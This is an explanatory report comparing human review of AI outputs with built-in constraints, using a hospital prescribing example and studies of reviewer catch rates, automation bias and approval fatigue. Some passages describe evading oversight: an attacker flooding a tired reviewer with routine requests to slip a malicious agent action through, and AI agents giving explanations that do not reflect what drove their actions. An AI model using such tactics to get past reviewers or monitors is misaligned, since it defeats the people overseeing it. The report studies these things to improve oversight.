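# Human review of AI outputs and constraints built into the system: when each is enough

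## What is the difference between reviewing an AI's output and constraining the system?

An organisation can guard against an AI system's bad outputs by having people check what the system produces or by limiting what it can compute, recommend or do. Human review is an organisational control, a safeguard that works through people and procedures. A limit built into the system is a computational control, which operates whether or not anyone checks the outputs.

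The distinction is older than today's AI agents. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on how developers might safely give outsiders access to AI systems, separated "procedural" from "software-level" controls. In its example, a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data. Or the developer could leave the model alone, vet the users, and turn away anyone who hopes to diagnose with it. Neither approach involves reading outputs. Vetting users is still an organisational control, so that category is wider than output review, which is a person's check of a finished output before anyone uses it or it takes effect. The computational counterpart of organisational control is built-in constraint, which is any limit inside the system on its data, computation, outputs or actions.

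Suppose a hospital runs a system that reads patients' records and drafts medication suggestions, each with a drug, a dose and a schedule. It produces 1,000 drafts a day, and 10 of them are dangerous, or 3,650 a year. The prevalence of bad drafts, meaning their share of everything a checker sees, is 1%. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), warns that a 1% error rate can hide a great many errors, or a few with unacceptable consequences.

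The hospital's organisational control is a pharmacist who must approve each draft before it reaches the ward. Its computational control is a dose table: software compares every draft with the maximum dose and frequency for that drug and blocks any draft above the limit. The same two measures apply to both. The catch rate is the share of bad drafts that the check stops, and a false block is an acceptable draft that it stops by mistake. If the pharmacist stopped 8 of the 10 dangerous drafts and sent back 20 of the 990 sound ones, the catch rate would be 80%, with 20 false blocks, and two dangerous drafts would still reach the ward that day. (Those figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

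### Where a control can act

One of the ten involves a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who needs methotrexate, a drug that such patients take once a week. The draft reads "once a day", a mistake that can kill. The hospital and its supplier had eight places where they could stop it.

Two of them come long before the patient. The supplier chose the training data, and could have removed old prescriptions that contain the same mistake. It also shaped the model's behaviour in training. In one common method, described by datos.gob.es, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Their choices train a second model, which is used to adjust the first. Pharmacists doing that work could have marked down responses that included daily methotrexate. However, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a model may remain capable of a bad output that it does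 not normally give, and someone who retrains it can undo the restraint.

Designers can next constrain the inputs. The system works from a doctor's request, the patient's record and whatever else it retrieves, and any of these can be wrong or tampered with. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes checks on what users type, what tools return and what the system has stored in memory. The hospital's version might block a draft when the record does not give the reason for the drug. Designers can also limit what the model writes during generation. They can give it standing instructions, which it may not follow, or make it fill in a form whose schedule field offers only "weekly" for methotrexate in arthritis, so it cannot enter "daily".

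After the AI writes a draft, an automatic filter can check it and block or pass it without human review. The dose table is one such filter. Others use a second model trained to check outputs; *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions run-time checks cover, cites Llama Guard as an example.

If the hospital lets the system place orders as well as draft them, the system is an AI agent, and software can intervene at one more point. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and separate controlling which data a system may read from controlling what it may do. An action monitor controls what the system may do by checking each action just before the agent carries it out and stopping it if necessary. These checks may cover permissions, budgets or compliance with a policy,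 according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which also lists dry runs and spending caps among the usual defences. In the hospital, a monitor could refuse to release more than four doses of methotrexate a month to an arthritis patient, even if the draft order called for more.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes checkpoints where experts review, validate or override a system's decisions before they take effect, sometimes only for cases that cross a threshold of risk or uncertainty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on this stage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can still step in before the output does any harm.

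The last stage is correction after release, when a nurse questions the schedule, the doctor cancels the order, and the supplier patches the model. How much this helps depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, as in Manheim and Homewood's example, but nobody can undo a week of daily doses that a patient has already swallowed. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), stopping an action beforehand is often safer than filtering afterwards because some harms are irreversible.

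### When a control acts, and what applies it

Either a mechanism or a person can apply a control, and either can act before or after an output exists. Training is a mechanism that acts before, and pharmacists are people who act after, but many other controls involve mechanisms that act after or people who act before.

| | A person applies it | A mechanism applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during generation | A manager decides which wards may use the system | Cleaned training data; trained behaviour; the input check; the "weekly" form field |
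| After generation, before the output takes effect | The pharmacist approves or rejects the draft | The dose table; the action monitor |
| After the output takes effect | A doctor cancels the order | Software reverses an order automatically |

Sorting safeguards only by when they act hides whether they depend on a person, which an organisation needs to know. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), for instance, classes both escalation to a person and automatic rollback as "corrective". Both happen after something has gone wrong, but escalation also needs someone on duty to respond, even in the middle of the night.

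An automatic filter is hard to classify because it is computational but, like the pharmacist, acts on a finished output. Manheim and Homewood allow two descriptions. The filter can be treated as an outside check on the model, or the model and filter can be treated as a single system with a limit that its designers set in advance. They prefer to judge the whole system. The filter also counts as part of the system here, and so as a built-in constraint, because its designers decided what it would block before the draft existed, and a blocked draft never reaches a user.

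This is a choice about where to draw a boundary. Manheim and Homewood make the same point with a factory line that has a human quality inspector at the end, which one can treat as two parts or as one. The hospital could likewise count the pharmacist as part of "the system", but it would then lose the comparison that matters for safety, because a tired pharmacist and an incomplete dose table let errors through for different reasons.

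Even if the filter counts as built in, it still runs after the model produces its output. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, output checks use more computing power and time than input checks because they must wait for the model's output and process more data. Also, neither a filter nor a pharmacist who receives only the draft can check a fact that the draft omits, such as an allergy recorded elsewhere.

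Filters and other built-in constraints can be hard or learned. A hard constraint applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input, while a learned constraint relies on a trained model and so has an error rate.

### Approving, watching and setting the rules

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a person's role in an AI system, but it is too broad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the phrase mixes several traditions: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses are used for further training. The paper also observes that with consumer chatbots, much of the job falls to users, whom providers advise to check important information.

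Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is to ask what would happen without the person. If the process could not produce a decision, the person is a gate. If the process would finish anyway, but the person could stop or change the result, the person is a switch. A widely used scale of automation levels treats these as neighbouring steps. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind.

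The hospital example supports them. Suppose the pharmacist must sign every draft and is called away one day. No drafts reach the ward, and patients wait. Now suppose each draft goes out after ten minutes unless the pharmacist objects. On the same day, all 1,000 go out, including the 10 dangerous ones. When nobody is there, a gate causes delay and a switch allows harm. A pharmacist who is there but signs without reading still counts as a gate by this definition, but lets through the same drafts as an unattended switch. Baum and Laux accept that routine sign-off puts a person in the causal chain without making that person an overseer.

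The delay before someone reviews a draft is a poor guide to their role, which depends on whether the draft waits for their decision. If the pharmacist reviews the day's drafts in one batch each evening and the hospital releases them only afterwards, every draft still waits. If the hospital releases them at once and the pharmacist reads the log in the evening, the review can help improve the next day's drafts but comes too late to stop any already released.

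In the third role, people set limits in advance and revise them based on experience. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. The more common label is "human in command". *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) attributes that label, along with "in the loop" and "on the loop", to European Union guidelines from 2019. The two labels do not match exactly, because the people in command, as datos.gob.es describes them, also audit results and can suspend the system.

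At the hospital, a committee of doctors and pharmacists writes the dose table. The table contains a good deal of human judgement, which the committee exercised beforehand about patients it had to imagine. It is still a computational control because software applies it to each draft.

One person can hold several of these roles. The pharmacist who signs drafts may also sit on the committee. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to judge it, and they suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such levels in hospital radiology. A system designer watches for a gradual decline in performance across many patients and retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report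 for one patient, which is the only one of these interventions that can help the patient whose report was wrong.

### Why the choice matters

An organisation can introduce review by naming a reviewer and writing a procedure, without changing the AI system. Review also keeps judgement with a person, who can weigh cases that no rule covers, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls it a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. But review is harder to carry out than to introduce. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), many organisations treat the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of control, and the EDPS thinks that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. At one minute a draft, the hospital's 1,000 drafts take almost 17 hours of a pharmacist's time each day. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of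 checking it oneself, may also make the checks less reliable. Built-in constraints avoid the time problem because they work at any speed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. But somebody must specify the limits in advance, and they argue that a constraint is enough without human oversight only if its designers have formalised every relevant scenario in which the limits need to apply. A rule that no patient may take methotrexate more than once a week would have stopped the dangerous draft, but without an exception it would also block some cancer treatments that give the drug on consecutive days.

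## What does a human reviewer need in order to catch a bad output?

The methotrexate rule has no exception for cancer patients, but a pharmacist could make one. To do so, the pharmacist has to see the diagnosis, know how doctors treat each disease, have time to notice a mistake, and have the authority to refuse the draft. If any of these is missing, a dangerous draft can go through.

### What has to be in place

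A reviewer needs access to the information that would reveal an error, a condition Gaube and colleagues call information availability. If the screen shows only the draft, a correct daily dose for a cancer patient looks the same as a dangerous one for a patient with arthritis. A useful cue may be hidden, arrive too late or be scattered across several systems. Even if it reaches the screen, the reviewer still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

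Training may make an AI model's errors harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on AI-written safety research, argues that training on human feedback pushes outputs towards looking correct to human judges. Judges mark down the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they miss. The paper also argues that AI errors will probably look unlike the human errors that reviewers know how to spot.

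The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the AI, such as the patient's record and a drug reference. The system's own explanation of its draft is a poor substitute because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes, AI agents can give reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions.

Knowledge is no use to a reviewer who can't act on it or has no wish to. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require four things of an effective overseer:

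- causal power, the means to intervene
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it
- self-control, which a tired or drunk overseer lacks
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly

An employer can accidentally undermine the last of these. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. In the hospital, approving a draft might take one click, while rejecting it means phoning a doctor and writing down a reason.

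Reviewers need enough time to check the outputs. In an exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to review 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They were given a sample solution to check the answers against. Many of them tried to check every answer anyway, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

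### Telling good from bad, and being willing to say stop

Some drafts are hard to judge even in good conditions. A dose may be unusually high but defensible, and the pharmacist has to decide how much doubt justifies sending it back. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people checking AI. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence).

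The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the catch rate, F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The pharmacist in the earlier illustration stopped 8 of 10 dangerous drafts and 20 of 990 sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9.

Pharmacists who are equally good at telling safe drafts from dangerous ones can still differ in how willing they are to object. With that same sensitivity, a more reluctant pharmacist who sends back just 5 sound drafts a day would catch about 6 of the 10 dangerous ones. A more suspicious one who sends back 99 sound drafts would catch 9 or 10.

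A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, and the hospital has two ways to raise the rate. It can improve pharmacists' sensitivity, for example by putting the diagnosis next to the dose. Or it can tell them to object whenever they are in doubt, which means more delays and more annoyed doctors.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether the reviewer missed an error.

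### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and other researchers have since found it in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

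Even experts can miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw were cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

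Evans and colleagues attribute most of this to response bias, because when cancer is rare, people are less willing to call an ambiguous image abnormal and stop searching sooner. The lower false alarm rate in the clinic (20% against 27%) fits that account, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity may also have fallen, since the formula above gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 50 cancers that gap could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

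About 1% of the hospital's drafts are dangerous, so its pharmacist is in the low-prevalence condition. The radiologists' miss rates may not carry over to prescriptions, but if they did, about three dangerous drafts would get through each day instead of one.

Particular kinds of error are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item separately. If, once a month, the hospital's system writes "daily" for a weekly methotrexate dose, the error appears in about one draft in 30,000, and a pharmacist who is alert to more common mistakes may still miss it.

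Adding a second pharmacist helps less than it seems to. If each missed 20% of dangerous drafts, 4% would get past both if their misses were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same drafts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studied people who sort images of blood cells, reports that people who see the same low rate of errors do tend to miss the same ones.

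The effect is also hard to train away. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn". One method that has worked in the laboratory, according to Evans and colleagues, is to show people a burst of images with many targets before the real search.

### How a better AI can weaken its reviewer

As an AI's mistakes become rarer, its reviewer may catch a smaller share of them, but that doesn't always make the whole arrangement less safe. If an improved system produces one dangerous draft a day instead of ten, a pharmacist who misses every one still lets through fewer than the two a day in the original illustration.

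The combined result can get worse, though, if people stop contributing what they know. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI.

Reviewers can sensibly put somewhat less effort into checking the output of a better tool. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a rational person would spend checking a draft. Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error. If there is one, V minutes of checking will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it takes up c minutes of somebody's time later. To minimize the total expected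 time, the checker should stop once the chance of an undetected error has fallen to κ/(c − R).

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, each draft is worth checking for about 12 minutes, compared with less than a minute if it makes errors in 1%. In both cases, 8 or 9 wrong drafts in every 1,000 get through. The better AI saves a lot of time, but the finished work is no safer until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold, where checking is no longer worth the time.

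If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts but the checker believes the rate is only 1%, the checker spends less than a minute on each draft, and about 85 wrong drafts get through for every 1,000 checked. These figures depend on the assumed search curve, but Lijo shows that under any curve, too much trust never makes the work slower or more accurate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, not with people. When the model was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

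Lijo's checker also takes into account all the consequences of a missed error, which in practice often fall on somebody else. The way reviewers are paid can weaken their incentive to check even further. A pharmacist who approves all of the hospital's 1,000 drafts unread is right about 990 of them. One who stops 8 dangerous drafts but sends back 20 sound ones is right about only 978, so a bonus for accuracy would go to the pharmacist who didn't read the drafts. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, and that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

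However, choosing a worse AI to keep people alert has limits. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who performed the task by hand.

### Whether there is enough time

At three minutes each, carefully reading the hospital's 1,000 daily drafts takes 50 hours. One pharmacist working eight hours could spend about 29 seconds on each draft, or read 160 carefully and approve the other 840 unread. Reading them all carefully would take more than six pharmacists who did nothing else.

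*Flow-by-Flow* puts this into a general model of supervisory load. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

In the hospital, V × L is 50 hours and C is 8. The coverage ratio, C/(V × L), is therefore 0.16.

In the same model, V × p × (1 − d) errors go undetected in each period, where p is the chance that an output contains an error and d is the chance that the reviewer detects it. Suppose the pharmacist catches 80% of the dangerous ones among the 160 drafts read properly and none among the rest. Then d is about 0.13, and nearly 9 of the day's 10 dangerous drafts reach the ward. The hospital's records would show only one or two errors caught per day, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the AI is working well.

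Spreading the time evenly over every draft doesn't solve the problem, because people review less well when they are rushed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

L includes more than reading. The reviewer also has to work out what kind of statement each passage is, judge it by the right standard, and deal with the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI does little to shorten the first and last of these tasks.

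*Flow-by-Flow* is most pessimistic about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load must eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. The year t in which this happens is given by

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at),

where g is the yearly growth of load, s is the initial ratio of capacity to load, and a is the yearly increase in capacity as a share of its starting level. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay level, doubling the number of reviewers buys only 2.6 years.

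This growth argument applies less to a hospital, where the number of patients limits the number of drafts. The paper presents V × L ≤ C as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and both L and the required depth are hard to measure. But precise values hardly matter for the hospital, because one pharmacist could review fewer than half the drafts even at one minute each.

### When more review makes a system less safe

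*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how an organisation short of reviewers could make oversight worse by sending them as much as possible. In the model, a coding agent proposes actions such as deleting files or releasing software. An action monitor, which Turan calls a guard, scores the risk of each action and either lets it run or escalates it to a person.

Turan assumes that the person tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the person judges a dangerous action correctly is

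r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C here is a number of reviews, not hours as in *Flow-by-Flow*. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, falling to 20% after 65. Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 actions, most chosen to be hard to judge, and varied how many the guard escalated.

| Reviews before the person tires (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
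|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the guard escalates some requests to the human reviewer, but not all of them. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions run without review, and if it escalates too many, the reviewer spends attention on harmless requests and has less left for the dangerous ones.

These results come from a simulation, not a study of people. Turan states that the peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. If C were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire during the test, and escalating everything would be safest. Real people also make mistakes when fresh, so Turan regards the shares of dangerous actions in the table as lower bounds.

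Under the same assumption, an attacker can try to get a malicious action approved by burying it among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, with C = 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless requests gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

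Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill are separate processes that develop over very different lengths of time, but Turan's curve represents a reviewer's decline as a single process.

Automation bias can affect a pharmacist's review of even the first draft of the morning, when the pharmacist is rested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a related tendency called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also rely on misleading shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The hospital could ask pharmacists to write a schedule before seeing the draft, but they would then be doing much of the AI's work themselves.

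Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. A pharmacist may read the first 50 drafts closely and click through the 500th, even though they trust the AI no more than they did at the start of the day. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are also bad at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, so quiet spells don't necessarily help. Shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and fewer requests can reduce fatigue.

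Loss of skill takes longer, and a rest does not reverse it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when a machine fails. A pharmacist who only approves drafts may gradually forget how to work out a difficult dose, and a new recruit may never learn. The remedy is regular practice without the AI, which takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

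The hospital needs to know which problem it has, because the remedies differ. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of slipping known cases into normal work could become a routine audit. The hospital could plant dangerous drafts in the pharmacist's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the ward, and record how many the pharmacist catches and how many safe drafts the pharmacist wrongly blocks. If both fall, the pharmacist has probably become less willing to object, as one would expect from automation bias. If catches fall while false blocks hold steady or rise, the pharmacist is getting worse at telling dangerous drafts from safe ones, which suggests lost skill or fatigue. Comparing the start of a shift with the end would help separate those two.

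## How often do people catch AI errors in practice?

Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue, as the hospital could do, is also the most direct way to measure how many errors people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Under manual review, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command.

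### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

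With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The setting may have distorted the result more. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, whereas a programmer who approves the wrong command at work may lose a week of code. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative, and it published the result to explain why that alternative was becoming the default.

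Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but so might differences between the early and late testers, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have been the ones who approved requests fastest. Either way, the testers did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer does when most tired.

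Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, but in ordinary use people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused safe commands at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with 1.4 for the radiologists who read mammograms in the clinic. This estimate is rough because the 3% rate comes from other people. At that sensitivity, the testers could have caught 80% of the dangerous commands only by refusing about half of the safe ones, so telling them to be more suspicious would not have helped much. To do better, they probably needed to read the requests, which many may not have done.

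### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. The planted command is stronger evidence that many approvals involve little checking.

Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 13.6% applies only to commands that somebody sees, and the human catch rate for the rest is zero.

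Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't.

The same users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan before starting, rejecting 39% of plans. This rate doesn't show that reviewing plans helps people catch errors, because a rejected plan may not contain one. The user may want a smaller change, prefer another method, or have thought of something new. A user can also like a plan and approve it without noticing that one of its steps will delete the wrong files. To separate preference from detection, someone would have to plant flaws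 in plans and count how many people find them, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

The 39% counts against one explanation of the 97%, that people defer to the AI regardless of the question. People are willing to refuse when the question comes up less often and is about what they want done.

### Plenty of checking, often of the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do between receiving an AI's work and accepting it. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a supplied test in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

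Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They seldom skipped checking altogether:

| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

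Participants most often missed defects early in the review. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but a person has to think of refunds to try that test. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

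In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. Reviewers asked to escalate the cases they felt unsure about would therefore have escalated few of the tasks where they missed the defect.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that extra time must have gone into fixing it.

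Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better things to check. Practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing the agent fail may also have helped for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

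The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues planted, since participants fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. Two thirds of the agent's outputs were wrong in some way, which should have made participants more alert than they would be at work, but one said the tasks felt too unimportant to put much effort into.

### Doctors and nurses given wrong advice

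Clinicians have more training than most reviewers and more reason to care. Several recent experiments have given them deliberately wrong AI advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors had error-free suggestions, while for the other half the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors with error-free suggestions named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

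Those averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three untampered cases, the second group got about 62% of the tampered ones right. So the wrong advice misled some doctors, but most still reached the correct diagnosis. The trial had no group working without AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. It also had no group without the course, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

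*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions with consultations in which they could not. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant ran in all of them. When its suggestions were wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of cases, after statistical adjustment. When they were wrong and hidden, the figure was 39%. The difference could be due to chance. Still, the 39% is a warning about experiments without this comparison, which could attribute to the AI's influence mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Hard cases lead doctors and AI to the same wrong answer independently, and reviewers will miss those errors even if they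 have no bias towards the AI.

The doctors did better overall with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. Doctors working without the assistant also could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the assistant more than it would in a real clinic.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 self-reported registered nurses and 9 self-reported physicians to each accept or reject 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong. Participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and 16% of the correct ones (the false-block rate), which gives a d′ of about 1. They accepted the other half of the wrong recommendations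 even though they said they trusted these less, on average, than the correct ones. They also found out after every answer whether the AI had been right, so they could see that it was wrong about half the time. The true catch rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

Long experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The problem may not be specific to AI, because in another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much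 when they thought it came from a human expert.

All of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a working system would give: 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammogram study, 3 of 6 for the doctors in Pakistan, and 11 of 21 for the nurses. They therefore overstate the total harm bad advice would do in a clinic. Because of the prevalence effect, they may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

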